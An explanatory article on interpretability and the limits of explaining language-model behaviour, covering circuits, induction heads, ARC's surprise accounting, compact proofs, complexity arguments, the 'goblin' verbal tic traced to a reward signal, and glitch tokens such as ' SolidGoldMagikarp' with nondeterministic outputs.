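# Model behaviours with no compact mechanism and the limits of explanation

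## What it means to explain a model's behaviour

Interpretability is the study of why neural networks, the systems behind today's chatbots, produce the outputs they do. Its best-known results trace a behaviour to a small part of a network. Researchers have not been able to do this for other behaviours, which seem to come from many small numerical biases spread through the whole network. These biases depend partly on the random numbers from which training started. Whether anyone can explain such behaviours depends on what counts as an explanation.

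### Weights, seeds and training

A language model is a function that takes in a stretch of text and returns a probability for every possible next piece of text. These probabilities depend on the model's weights, the numbers that set how strongly each part of the network acts on the parts after it. GPT-2 small, an old OpenAI model that researchers still use as a standard test case, has about 124 million weights, and large current models have billions or trillions. As Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* explains, nobody knows how to pick good values in advance, so developers start with random ones, called the model's initialization.

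The random values come from a generator that turns a single number, the seed, into a long, repeatable stream of random-looking numbers. Two runs of the same code with the same seed start from identical weights, while changing the seed changes practically every starting weight. The seed also determines other random choices, such as the order of the training data.

Training then adjusts the weights by gradient descent. The model assigns probabilities to the next piece of some real text, and a quantity called the loss measures how little probability it gave to what in fact came next. For each weight, the training algorithm computes how the loss would change if that weight moved slightly, and moves it a short way in the direction that lowers the loss:

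$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \, \frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

Here $L$ is the loss and $\eta$ is a small number that sets the length of the step. The algorithm repeats this step a great many times, each time starting from where the previous one ended, so the initialization can affect the finished network. The loss depends only on the predictions, not on whether a person could understand the resulting weights.

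Models process text in units called tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Each token has an embedding, a list of numbers that stands for it inside the model (768 numbers in GPT-2 small). In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, these lists pass through a stack of layers. A layer contains attention heads, which carry information from one position in the text to another, and a block called an MLP, which transforms the information at each position separately. Heads and MLPs all add their results to a running vector, the residual stream. Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, writes the stream at position $i$, as it enters a given layer, as

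$$x_i = \mathrm{emb}(t_i) + \mathrm{pos}(i) + \sum_{c} \Delta_c(i)$$

where $\mathrm{emb}(t_i)$ is the token's embedding, $\mathrm{pos}(i)$ encodes its position, and $\Delta_c(i)$ is whatever component $c$ in an earlier layer has added. After the last layer the model converts the vector into a score for every token in its vocabulary. The sum is a gift to anyone looking for explanations, because one can take out a single term and see what happens. It also leaves room for an unwelcome possibility, namely that an output rests on thousands of terms, none of which matters much alone.

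After this first long run, developers usually fine-tune the resulting base model, training it further on a smaller body of data, for instance to make it answer questions politely. Full fine-tuning changes all the weights. LoRA, which takes less compute, keeps each original weight matrix $W$ fixed and trains a small addition to it, so that the model uses $W + BA$, where $B$ and $A$ are thin matrices. For a 768 by 768 matrix, which has 589,824 entries, an addition of rank 8 has only 12,288 numbers to train.

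In distillation, a student model trains on the outputs of a teacher model and learns to imitate them. Many recent models also write a chain of thought, a passage of reasoning that comes before the answer and reads like an explanation of it. Researchers call this reasoning faithful if the factors it mentions are the ones that produced the answer. Its faithfulness needs to be checked because the reasoning is itself an output of the network.

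### Circuits, and how researchers test them

In *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, Olah compares a trained network to a compiled computer program. The weights correspond to the program's binary code, and the activations (the numbers the network computes as it processes an input) correspond to the contents of memory while the program runs. Programmers can reverse-engineer binaries, which gives some reason to hope that networks can be reverse-engineered too. But Olah also concludes from the comparison that nobody should expect a short explanation of a whole network, any more than of a whole operating system.

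Explaining a single behaviour is a more modest goal. The explanation is usually a circuit, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines as a subgraph of the network's computation, made up of some of its components and the connections that carry information between them. The claim that a circuit carries out a task is causal, and researchers test it by interfering with the network.

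The simplest intervention is ablation, which replaces a component's activations with zeros, or with their average over many texts, to check whether the behaviour breaks. This is crude, because a component may matter for reasons unrelated to the behaviour under study. If a model completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome", an ablation that ruins the answer may have disabled a component that retrieves facts about landmarks, or one that only detects that the text is in English.

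Activation patching, which copies activations between runs, is more precise. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes the procedure for this example. Researchers run the model on "The Louvre is in" and save its activations. They then run it on "The Colosseum is in" while overwriting one component's activations with the saved ones, and measure how far the output shifts from "Rome" towards "Paris". Repeating this for each component shows where in the model the difference between the two landmarks affects the output. The method does not pick up what the prompts share, such as the language and the type of question, because that stays constant.

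Copying activations between two runs gives different information depending on the direction. Suppose one prompt elicits the behaviour and a corrupted version of it does not. Copying activations from the corrupted run into the original shows which components are needed for the behaviour, while copying from the original into the corrupted run shows which are enough to restore it. The two sets of components can differ, most often because of redundancy. If either of two heads can do a job alone, ablating one of them changes nothing, so a researcher who ablates heads one at a time will conclude that neither matters. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) reports a small network in which the strongest head reached 98% accuracy with all the other heads in its layer switched off, yet the weaker heads together could compensate when it was switched off.

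According to Barez and colleagues, a circuit is rarely small, necessary and sufficient all at once, and it typically accounts for 60 to 80% of the variance in the behaviour it is meant to explain.

### The induction circuit

One mechanism comes close to the ideal. Suppose a passage mentions "vintage cars" and the word "vintage" turns up again further on. Most language models will now give "cars" a raised probability. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, attribute this to two attention heads in different layers. The head in the earlier layer, a previous-token head, copies information about each token into the position after it, so that the position of "cars" now carries a trace of "vintage". The head in the later layer, the induction head, operates at the second "vintage". It attends to positions whose trace matches the current token, which leads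 it to "cars", and it raises the score of the token it finds there. Written as a rule, with A and B for any two tokens:

[A][B] … [A] → [B]

This is a good explanation partly because it is short. The rule fits on one line and covers every pair of tokens, including pairs in random strings that no training text contained. Induction heads work on those strings, where a memorized table of common word pairs would fail. Olsson and colleagues use random strings to identify induction heads.

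The account is more persuasive still because it makes predictions about networks other than the one that suggested it. A single head computes its attention from only the two tokens it compares, with no access to what came before either of them, so the trick needs two layers. One-layer models do fail to learn it. Olsson and colleagues then altered the design so that each head could blend a token's information with that of the token before it, which removes the need for the first head. With this change, one-layer models learned to predict text markedly better as the preceding passage grew longer, an ability they otherwise lack. When the researchers removed induction heads from small attention-only models, nearly all of that ability disappeared. They had no such ablations for their largest models, and describe their evidence there as mainly correlational.

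Wang's measurements on GPT-2 small show how much the two-head account simplifies. Wang gave the model 128 random tokens followed by an exact copy of them, and measured how much better it predicted the copy than the original. Freezing the outputs of the five known induction heads at their average values removed 60.8% of this advantage. Wang also selected a group of 30 heads, including those five, using only the geometry of the weights. Freezing this group removed 94.7% of the advantage, while freezing random groups of 30 heads with the same distribution across layers removed a median of 1.9%.

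So copying in GPT-2 small depends on about a fifth of the model's 144 heads and hardly at all on a randomly chosen fifth. The ablation does not show what each of the other 25 heads contributes, though Wang takes them to be redundant parts that do the same job. The rule is as short as before, but the list of parts that carry it out is longer, so whether the two together still count as compact depends on how one measures compactness.

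### Three meanings of "why"

Someone who asks why a model wrote a certain word may want to know any of three things. The training question is what in the data, the rewards or the procedure gave the model this behaviour. The mechanism question is what in the finished network produces it. The contrast question is why the model wrote this word and not another that would have served as well. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, separate the first two and argue that interpretability researchers mostly study why a model gave some output on some input and neglect why it developed the behaviour.

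For induction, answering the mechanism question also answers the contrast question. The model favours "cars" over "wine" because "cars" followed "vintage" earlier in the passage. If "wine" had followed "vintage" instead, the same two heads would have favoured "wine". The training question has a partial answer. The heads form abruptly early in training, during the same period in which the model gets better at using earlier text.

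Having one of the three answers does not always mean having the others. Chatbots have verbal tics, which *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) defines as recurrent expressions only weakly tied to what the occasion calls for. One well-documented example is the tendency of some OpenAI models to mention goblins. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that after the release of GPT-5.1, use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% and use of "gremlin" by 52%, mostly in metaphors where nothing called for either creature.

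OpenAI's investigators found that training was a large part of the cause. At the time, ChatGPT offered a selectable "Nerdy" personality, which accounted for 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all mentions of goblins. OpenAI had trained it with reinforcement learning, a method that scores a model's answers and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. In 76.2% of the datasets they checked, the score meant to encourage nerdiness was higher for answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" than for answers to the same problem without them. As mentions of the creatures increased under the Nerdy setting, they increased at nearly the same relative rate outside it. Some of the model's own text mentioning goblins then went into later fine-tuning data, which reinforced the habit.

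This answers the training question well, although OpenAI reports no comparison run without the offending reward, which would have been the cleanest test. It does not answer the mechanism question, because OpenAI identifies no head, circuit or direction in the activations. Such a mechanism may well exist, but OpenAI did not need to find it because it was looking for a cause it could remove from training.

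The contrast question is little easier to answer. A reward for playful creature metaphors explains why creatures spread, but hardly why these ones spread rather than others. The investigators found that raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had also become tics, while most mentions of frogs were legitimate. Fantasy games might explain the ogres, but not the pigeons. A reward can also only amplify a word that the model already produces occasionally. OpenAI's description of the feedback loop begins with rewarded examples that happen to contain a tic, so it doesn't explain where the first goblins came from.

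Some short fact about the training text might explain why ChatGPT mentioned goblins so often. But perhaps thousands of weights each made the word "goblin" slightly more likely, and many of those small effects came from the initialization, so that the same training from another seed would have favoured a different animal. Nobody has published that experiment. If the animal did change with the seed, the goblins would differ from induction. In *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024), small models trained from several seeds all formed at least one previous-token head and one induction head. The heads' positions within their layers varied, but the same rule described them in every model. There may be no such rule behind a word that changes with the seed.

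A compact mechanism is a description of what produces a behaviour that is far shorter than the network itself and still predicts the behaviour well. A behaviour is diffuse if it arises from many small contributions across the network and no small group of them accounts for most of the effect. For a diffuse behaviour that depends on the seed, "it was the seed" is a true answer to the contrast question, but it lets nobody predict the word without running the whole training again. The complete list of weights does predict it, but that list is exactly as long as the network. Studying many seeds and reporting what they have in common doesn't help either. Biderman and colleagues point out that this treats whatever is specific to a seed as noise, but here that is what needs to be explained. It is therefore unclear what anyone can still explain about such a behaviour. It is also unclear how anyone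 could know that they had met one, since a failed search for a compact mechanism may only mean that the search used the wrong tools.

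## How to tell whether a mechanism is compact

Testing the claim that a behaviour has no compact mechanism requires a numerical definition of "compact". The definition should account for the length of an explanation and how much of the behaviour it leaves unpredicted. Both can be measured in bits, where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. A longer explanation is better only if it reduces the unpredicted part by more bits than it adds to the length.

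### Counting bits

Suppose a model has answered 1,000 yes-or-no questions, and a researcher wants to pass its answers on to a colleague who has the questions but not the model. Listing the answers takes 1,000 bits. Now suppose the answers follow a rule, such as "yes if the sentence contains a number", with 20 exceptions. The researcher can send the rule and then point out the 20 answers that break it. Picking one set of 20 out of all the possible sets takes

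$$\log_2 \binom{1000}{20} \approx 138 \text{ bits}$$

If the rule takes 60 bits to write down, the whole message is about 200 bits long, a fifth of the 1,000 bits needed to list the answers. If the answers came from coin flips, the message needs all 1,000 bits, because any rule that happened to fit some of them would typically take at least as many bits to state as it saved.

A diffuse behaviour would fall between these two. Suppose the answers depend on 40 small influences, each of which takes 12 bits to describe and removes 18 bits of uncertainty. Describing all 40 takes 480 bits and leaves 280 unexplained, for a total of 760. That is shorter than the list, so the behaviour has some structure. But the five influences that fit into 60 bits leave 910 bits unexplained, compared with 138 for the 60-bit rule. The test is therefore how fast the unexplained part shrinks as the explanation grows.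 It drops steeply at the start for a compact mechanism but declines slowly throughout for a diffuse one.

An explanation of a small set of a model's answers should be shorter than a list of those answers, as well as shorter than the network. Being shorter than the network is too easy a standard on its own. GPT-2 small takes about two billion bits to write down at 16 bits per weight, and a list of 1,000 answers takes far fewer.

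The result also depends on which inputs the explanation has to cover. Simas (2026), in *Less Is Harder Than More*, studied a handwritten-digit classifier that reads each image as 16 blocks, and asked how many blocks are needed to recover all its decisions. Eleven were enough for the 510 distinct images in a test set, but fifteen were needed for all 4.3 billion possible combinations of block values. These are counts of the classifier's inputs, not its internal parts, but a circuit that looks small on a test set may also need to be larger to cover every possible input.

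### Surprise accounting

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that does theoretical research on AI safety, has developed this kind of bookkeeping for neural networks. Its method, which ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* sets out, adds two quantities:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise given the explanation

The first term counts the free choices in the explanation, which are the places where something worked out for no apparent reason. The second measures how unlikely the behaviour would still be by chance, given the explanation.

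ARC's worked example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight true-or-false inputs. The inputs feed a top half and a bottom half, and a final gate combines the two. The gates look random, yet the output is TRUE for all 256 combinations of inputs. Without an explanation, each output is as uncertain as a coin flip, so the total surprise is 256 bits.

The final gate is an OR, which gives TRUE on three quarters of random inputs. Each TRUE therefore carries only $\log_2(1/0.75) \approx 0.415$ bits of surprise, or 106.25 bits for all 256. Specifying that the gate is an OR and not an AND takes one more bit, for a total of 107.25.

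The NOT gates are next. Each gate input in the top half has a counterpart in the bottom half. In the first layer, exactly one input of each pair passes through a NOT gate, and in later layers either both do or neither does. This makes the two halves disagree slightly more often than chance, which raises the probability of a TRUE to 0.78125. Specifying the pattern for 15 pairs takes 15 bits, which brings the total to 107.17, hardly an improvement.

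Finally, wherever the top half has an AND, the bottom half has an OR, and vice versa. This accounts for seven more pairs and saves seven more bits. It also makes the bottom half exactly the negation of the top half, because "not (A and B)" means "not A, or not B". A statement or its negation is always true, so nothing remains to explain. The total falls to 23 bits.

ARC can be confident that no better explanation exists because the example's author built the circuit, choosing the top half at random and then negating it. Nobody has this kind of knowledge about a trained network, so ARC instead compares an explanation's total surprise with the amount of optimization that training applied. If only one in $2^{40}$ settings of the weights performs as well as the trained one, training applied 40 bits of optimization. If the explanation's total surprise is no higher than that, there is no reason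 to expect a better one, and ARC calls this full understanding.

By this standard, researchers fully understand very little. ARC's *AlgZoo* presents a collection of tiny networks, including some that find the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. The smallest of these has 10 weights and reads two numbers, so it only has to find the smaller one. It is wrong about once in 13,000 tries. The explanation involves checking the signs of all ten weights and the sizes of four (14 bits), comparing two coefficients in each of four regions of the input space (4 bits), and confirming that in two other regions the coefficients agree to one part in $2^{11}$ (22 bits). The total is about 40 bits, which plausibly matches the optimization. ARC believes it more or less understands a second network, with 32 weights. A third has 432 weights, reads ten numbers, and is right 95.3% of the time. After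 substantial effort, ARC's researchers worked out what 5 of its 16 hidden neurons compute, but most of the other 11 have denser connections, and the network as a whole remains unexplained.

If a network has memorized a set of unrelated facts, the best explanation may be a table. ARC accepts the table as good enough if no other account has a lower total surprise. The best kind of explanation can change as a network trains. In grokking, a network first memorizes its training examples and then, after much more training, abruptly starts to get new examples right. According to *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), measures of the network's description length typically fall during this change. Whether a mechanism is compact therefore depends on the trained network as well as the task.

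If sixteen creatures would have suited the metaphors equally well, ChatGPT's choice of goblins carries $\log_2 16 = 4$ bits of surprise. Any mechanism takes more than four bits to describe, so for this fact alone, no explanation is better than "it happened to be goblins". A longer one is worth having only if it also predicts other things, such as the raccoons and pigeons, or which creature replaces goblins once developers suppress them. Showing that a mechanism is diffuse takes a large family of related choices, because a single odd word is too little data.

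### Compact proofs

ARC also supported a project that measures explanations by the proofs they make possible. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 one-layer transformers, each from a different seed, to read four whole numbers between 0 and 63 and output the largest. Their average accuracy was 99.92%. The models use a simple mechanism in which the single attention head attends about 3.4 times as strongly to any number as to the number one below it, and copies whatever it attends to.

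The researchers then wrote 102 strategies for proving a lower bound on a model's accuracy. In the terminology of *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), each strategy turns an explanation into a verifier, a program that reads the weights and returns a worst-case bound. The length of the proof is the amount of arithmetic the program performs.

| Proof strategy | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
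|---|---|---|
| Run the model on every input | $2^{47}$ | 99.9% |
| Check only cases with at most three distinct numbers | $2^{25}$ | 95.3% |
| Check pairs, assume the worst about the rest | $2^{21}$ | 34.9% |
| The same, using the fact that some parts barely vary | $2^{21}$ | 70.2% |

The first strategy requires no understanding of the model. The second uses the way the model's computation divides into separate paths, which reduces the computation required by a factor of about four million and lowers the guarantee by less than five percentage points. The last two rows take the same amount of computation, but one also uses the fact that certain quantities hardly change when one of the numbers does, which doubles its guarantee. Gross and colleagues also found that when a proof relied on a simplified picture of the attention head, the guarantee tended to be tighter for models that fitted the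 picture more closely. For these small models, then, shorter proofs do seem to come from better understanding, and the guarantee gets weaker where that understanding is wrong.

The method works poorly when there are many small errors, which is a problem for diffuse behaviours because they consist of many small effects. Several of the weight matrices in these models are close to very simple ones. When Gross and colleagues replaced each with its simple version and assumed that the leftover errors combined in the worst possible way, the bound on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee useless. The errors in the real model do not combine this way, and the researchers suspect that there is often no short explanation for this that a human could understand.

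ARC concludes that proof is too strict a standard for large networks, and compares the problem to the digits of π. Proving that a tenth of them are zeros is extraordinarily hard, but treating them as random gives one tenth immediately. ARC wants explanations of this second kind, which assume no structure beyond what someone has pointed out, and which researchers revise when they find more. For the same number-comparing models, ARC's estimate of this kind was much closer to their true accuracy than the proven bounds were.

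This choice matters a great deal for diffuse behaviours. A proof has to either bound thousands of small contributions one by one, which makes it enormous, or assume the worst about them, which makes it useless. This is true even if the contributions average out in some simple way, so the lack of a short proof is poor evidence that there is no short explanation.

### The complexity gap theorem

It would save a lot of searching if mathematics could rule out short explanations in advance. Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, has a theorem that might appear to do so. It uses Kolmogorov complexity: $K(f)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes the function $f$. Let $f$ be a model and $g$ a proposed explanation, also in the form of a function from inputs to outputs. The complexity gap theorem states that, for some constant $c$,

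$$K(g) < K(f) - c \;\Rightarrow\; f(x) \neq g(x) \text{ for at least one input } x$$

If $g$ agreed with $f$ on every input, the short program for $g$ would also compute $f$. Then $K(f)$ would be no larger than $K(g)$, contrary to the assumption.

The theorem is correct, and nearly true by definition. It guarantees only one disagreement, on an input that may never come up, and sets no minimum for the average error. In the example of the 1,000 answers, the 60-bit rule differs from the model's behaviour somewhere but is right 98% of the time, while a 60-bit description of the coin flips is right about half the time. The theorem applies equally to both, so it can't be used to tell whether a behaviour has a compact mechanism.

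A very large $K(f)$ also doesn't mean that good approximations must be long. *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI* (2026) proves this by taking a probability model and shifting a tiny amount of probability between two outputs that take an extremely long program to specify. The altered model has enormous Kolmogorov complexity, because comparing it with the original reveals those two outputs. But the original still predicts the altered model almost perfectly.

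A counting argument in Rao's paper is stronger. There are fewer than $2^{k+1}$ programs of at most $k$ bits, so they can compute fewer than $2^{k+1}$ functions. Fewer than one in $2^{99}$ of the $2^{1000}$ possible lists of 1,000 answers therefore has a description of 900 bits or less. In this sense, nearly all possible behaviours have no short description. But gradient descent does not pick behaviours at random from all possible ones, so the argument gives no information about the behaviours that training produces.

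The complexity gap theorem also concerns a model's whole function, whereas an interpretability researcher usually wants to explain one behaviour. The two can differ hugely. A language model that has absorbed millions of facts must have a high $K(f)$, and its induction heads still follow a rule that fits on one line. Rao makes a related point about explanations that only have to hold near one input. They can never be less accurate than the best global explanation of the same length, and if the function changes slowly, a single constant may do for a small enough neighbourhood. (Rao's stronger claim, that local explanations stay very short in larger neighbourhoods too, has a gap in its proof: the program returns a value for each subregion, but the count leaves out the bits needed to store those values.)

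### A short recipe for a long list of weights

A trained network's Kolmogorov complexity also differs from its number of weights, because the program and data that produced the network are enough to specify it. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, point out that fewer than 100 lines of code define a network that can learn to recognize objects, while training produces millions of weights. They argue that people understand such networks far better through the recipe for training them than through the weights, and suggest that neuroscientists might likewise learn more by studying how brains develop and learn.

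Lillicrap and Kording illustrate the difference with two games. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules never loses. Nobody knows a compact set of rules for Go. They picture Go as having a long tail of rules, so that after any small number of them, the rest still hold a lot of information about how to play better. This is the slow decline of a diffuse behaviour. They expect networks with broad, humanlike abilities to be even harder to compress than Go players, since such networks have to store arbitrary facts about the world. For example, no general principle would let anybody work out that balloons are made of rubber or foil, or that children and clowns often hold them.

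In this argument most of the incompressible information comes from the data. The seed adds very little by Kolmogorov's measure. If a run is exactly repeatable, whatever is peculiar to the resulting network lengthens the recipe by at most the length of the seed, say 32 bits, plus a small constant. But no one can use that recipe to predict anything about the network until they rerun the training. Any sensible definition of compactness therefore has to limit how much computation an explanation needs as well as how long it is. Proof length in Gross and colleagues' sense covers computation because it counts arithmetic operations.

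Lillicrap and Kording leave open whether trained networks have a compact description, since somebody may yet find an intermediate language in which to write one. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, state a similar hope as a conjecture, the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. Its strong form holds that humans can understand everything important for an intelligence's behaviour, provided the intelligence holds knowledge that amounts to explanations and falls within a certain "explanatory complexity class". The weak form replaces "everything" with "most". The conjecture would fail if networks relied heavily on what Ayonrinde and Jaburi call alien concepts, meaning concepts important to the computation that no effort could translate into human terms.

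They argue that interpretability research needs at least the weak form of the principle, since without it the field would be trying to explain systems that people cannot understand. This is a reason to want the principle to hold, but it is not evidence that it does, and they offer no other argument that the principle is true. They also leave the complexity class for others to define.

The optimists and the pessimists may disagree less than it seems. A table of a million facts about balloons and other objects is long, but a person can read every line of it, so Lillicrap and Kording could be right that networks are incompressible even if everything in them is understandable. Conversely, Ayonrinde and Jaburi note that a zip file is shorter than the original but no easier to understand. Their principle covers only what is important for behaviour, so even its strong form could be true if ChatGPT's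 preference for goblins over some other creature had no explanation.

### What a failed search is worth

Any explanation of a behaviour sets an upper bound on the length of the shortest one, but there is no comparable way to prove a lower bound, because no program can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general. In practice, then, people claim that a behaviour has no compact mechanism because they have looked for one and not found it.

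A mechanism that looks diffuse may still have a short description. Networks that learn modular addition (arithmetic on a clock face) are a standard test case. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) recounts that Nanda and colleagues explained most of such a network in 2023 but left its MLP as a black box. Zhong and colleagues described the MLP of a related network only by running through every input, which compressed nothing. The 2024 paper then gave a shorter account, in which the MLP performs numerical integration, approximating an area by adding up many small pieces. A sum of many small contributions can thus have a short description if they all follow one formula, as with the pressure of a gas. Lillicrap and Kording doubt that the gas comparison carries over to brains, because atoms of a gas are interchangeable and brain cells may each be unique. Whether the parts of a given network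 are interchangeable has to be checked. The way models pass traits to each other through unrelated data also looked diffuse until researchers traced much of it to a single direction in the activations.

Partial progress is also an unreliable guide. In ARC's Boolean circuit, the pattern of NOT gates lowered the total surprise by less than a tenth of a bit, and the next observation lowered it by 84 bits. A researcher who had stopped one step early would have concluded that the circuit had little structure left to find. Even checking a simplification can be infeasible. Simas proves that, for a system given as a circuit, deciding whether one input can be removed without ever changing the output is coNP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. Tools that search for circuits inside language models can return different results for the same model, so a single failure to find a circuit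 may be due to the tool's settings.

A failed search is stronger evidence that no compact mechanism exists if the search rarely misses one. Suppose the probability that there is none starts at 50%. If the search misses nine in ten compact mechanisms, finding nothing raises that probability to about 53%. If it misses only one in ten, the probability rises to about 91%. Nobody knows the miss rate for large language models, but ARC's difficulties with a network of 432 weights suggest that it is high. Researchers could measure it by building networks around known mechanisms and counting how often their tools recover them.

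## Glitch tokens: a known cause with unpredictable outputs

In early 2023, when asked to repeat the string " SolidGoldMagikarp", ChatGPT answered "distribute". The string is a glitch token, an entry in a model's vocabulary that the model handles wrongly, often because the training text hardly contained it. Researchers understand fairly well why such tokens fail, but it is much harder to explain why the answer was "distribute" rather than one of tens of thousands of other tokens.

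### How a token misses its training

Developers set a model's vocabulary before training the model. The usual method, byte-pair encoding, starts from single bytes and finds the most common pair of neighbouring units in a sample of text. It adds the joined pair to the vocabulary as a new token, and repeats this until the vocabulary is full.

A string only has to be frequent in that sample to become a token, and one document can make it frequent enough. In *Fishing for Magikarp*, Land and Bartolo (2024) traced several tokens related to Swiss German in the code model StarCoder2 to a single file of Wordle solutions sorted by dialect. The method also keeps fragments it creates while building longer tokens. GPT-2's vocabulary includes " TheNitrome", which was created as a step towards " TheNitromeFan" and rarely appears in text without the "Fan".

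The model then trains on a different body of text, which developers usually filter more carefully. If the filter removes the forum or log file that produced a token, the token stays in the vocabulary but training never uses it. The effect on its embedding $e$ follows from the update rule. Many developers add weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, so that in its simplest form the rule becomes

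$$e \leftarrow (1 - \eta\lambda)\, e - \eta \, \frac{\partial L}{\partial e}$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the decay. When a token does not occur in the text, changing its input embedding cannot change the model's predictions, so the gradient is zero and only the decay acts. After $T$ such steps the embedding is $(1-\eta\lambda)^T e_0$, where $e_0$ is its random starting value. With decay it shrinks towards zero. Without decay it remains exactly what the random number generator produced.

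In models that use the same embeddings for input and output, the output side matters too. A model scores each possible next token by taking the dot product of its final residual stream vector $h$ and that token's output embedding. For a token that is never the correct next token, the gradient of the loss with respect to its output embedding is $p_i h$, where $p_i$ is the probability the model gave it. Every training step therefore pushes all such embeddings away from $h$, and they end up pointing in roughly the same direction. These updates also give the tokens very low scores, which helps explain why models seem unable to output them.

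If the mismatch between the two bodies of text is the cause, a tokenizer should produce more glitch tokens when a model trains on text unlike the text used to build the tokenizer. Land and Bartolo's results fit this. The developers of GPT-NeoX 20B built its tokenizer from the same dataset they trained the model on, and Land and Bartolo confirmed only 10 under-trained tokens among the 993 they tested. OLMo 7B uses the same tokenizer with different training data, and they confirmed 178. The models differ in other ways too, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training data, but " SolidGoldMagikarp" shows the same pattern. It failed the test in GPT-J and Phi-2, which use GPT-2's tokenizer, but not in GPT-2.

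### Finding the tokens in the weights

Since embeddings record how much training a token received, Land and Bartolo could look for under-trained tokens without access to the training text. For models with separate input and output embeddings, they used the length of the input embedding, because under-trained tokens should have short ones. For models that share the embeddings, they took a set $R$ of tokens that training almost certainly never used, such as placeholders, and averaged their output embeddings:

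$$u = \frac{1}{|R|} \sum_{i \in R} e_i$$

They then measured how far each token's embedding points away from this average, using the cosine distance

$$d_i = 1 - \frac{e_i \cdot u}{\lVert e_i \rVert \, \lVert u \rVert}$$

A distance near zero means that the token's embedding has the same direction as those of the unused tokens.

Neither measure has a natural cut-off, so Land and Bartolo tested the most suspicious 2% of each vocabulary with prompts that make an ordinary token very easy to repeat. They counted a token as confirmed if the model always gave it a probability below 1%. Confirmed tokens typically made up 0.1 to 1% of the vocabulary.

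OLMo's developers supplied counts of how often each token occurs in its training data, so the indicators could be checked directly. The indicators tracked these counts from tokens that never occur to the most common ones. Running the repetition test on OLMo's entire vocabulary, not just the top 2%, found only 16 more failures. For this model, the evidence therefore supports well the claim that rarity in the data leads to unusual embeddings, which lead to failed repetition.

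The indicators of under-trained tokens depend on how developers set up training. In GPT-NeoX, each training step applied weight decay only to the weights it used, so the embeddings of unused tokens did not shrink to zero, though short embeddings were still a good indicator. The first version of OLMo had no weight decay on its embeddings, and only its output embeddings were informative.

### The discovery

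Rumbelow and Watkins (2023), in *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*, found these tokens by accident while sorting GPT token embeddings into clusters of related words. They looked up the token nearest to the centre of each cluster, expecting a typical member, but kept getting the same few odd strings, such as " SolidGoldMagikarp" and "cloneembedreportprint". Many of these were among the tokens closest to the centre of all 50,257 embeddings.

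They then asked a GPT-3 model to repeat every token in the vocabulary. After another round with ChatGPT, 374 tokens still caused trouble. Rumbelow and Watkins judged about 241 of them "merely confused". These were mostly fragments of familiar words, such as "bsite", which ChatGPT repeated as "website", and "ignty", which it repeated as "sovereignty". They judged the other 133 or so "truly weird". ChatGPT repeated " TheNitromeFan" as "182" and " guiActiveUn" as "reception". The GPT-3 model was more erratic. It answered a request to repeat "StreamerBot" with "You're a jerk", and it often evaded requests with replies such as "I can't hear you".

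Rumbelow and Watkins suggested, as a possible and partial explanation, that the model had little training on how to handle these strings. The strings looked as if they came from online shops, gaming logs and Reddit, which the more selective training text may have left out. They admitted they had no good argument for why the tokens should lie near the centre. Land and Bartolo's later account of the output embeddings explains why under-trained tokens lie close together in models with shared embeddings, but not why they lie at the centre of all the others.

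### Different answers at temperature zero

Rumbelow and Watkins sometimes got different answers when they repeated a prompt exactly, even with the temperature set to zero. Temperature controls how much randomness goes into choosing the next token. At zero, the system always takes the token with the highest score, so the same prompt should produce the same text. Yet "StreamerBot" led sometimes to the insult and sometimes to an evasion, and " guiActiveUn" led about equally often to "You are not a robot" and "You are a banana".

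They guessed that tiny rounding errors were changing the model's choice between answers with almost equal scores. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. For example, $(0.1 + 10^{20}) - 10^{20}$ comes out as 0, because adding 0.1 to such a huge number has no effect, while $0.1 + (10^{20} - 10^{20})$ comes out as 0.1.

This cannot be the full explanation, because the same program on the same hardware normally adds the numbers in the same order each time. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) identifies batch size as what changes the order. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, so the exact scores for one user's prompt depend on how many other people are using the server at that moment.

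To test this, the researchers sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to a large Qwen model at temperature zero and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". When they replaced the software with a version that adds numbers in the same order for every batch size, all 1,000 texts were the same.

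So Rumbelow and Watkins were right that rounding matters, but rounding alone would give the same error every time. The 2025 experiment did not involve glitch tokens or GPT-3, so applying its result to "You are a banana" is an inference, though a reasonable one. The experiment also shows that ordinary prompts can produce varying answers, but the Feynman texts took over a hundred tokens to diverge, while the answers to glitch tokens diverged within the first few words.

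That early divergence would make sense if glitch tokens leave the model with several answers of nearly equal score. *GlitchMiner* (2024) provides some indirect support. It is a tool that finds glitch tokens by searching for those that make the model's next-token prediction most uncertain, as measured by entropy:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

The search works well, which suggests that high uncertainty and glitches often occur together. But entropy measures how widely the probability is spread over all tokens, so it can be high even when one token is clearly more likely than any other. Rounding can change the answer only if the top two tokens are nearly tied.

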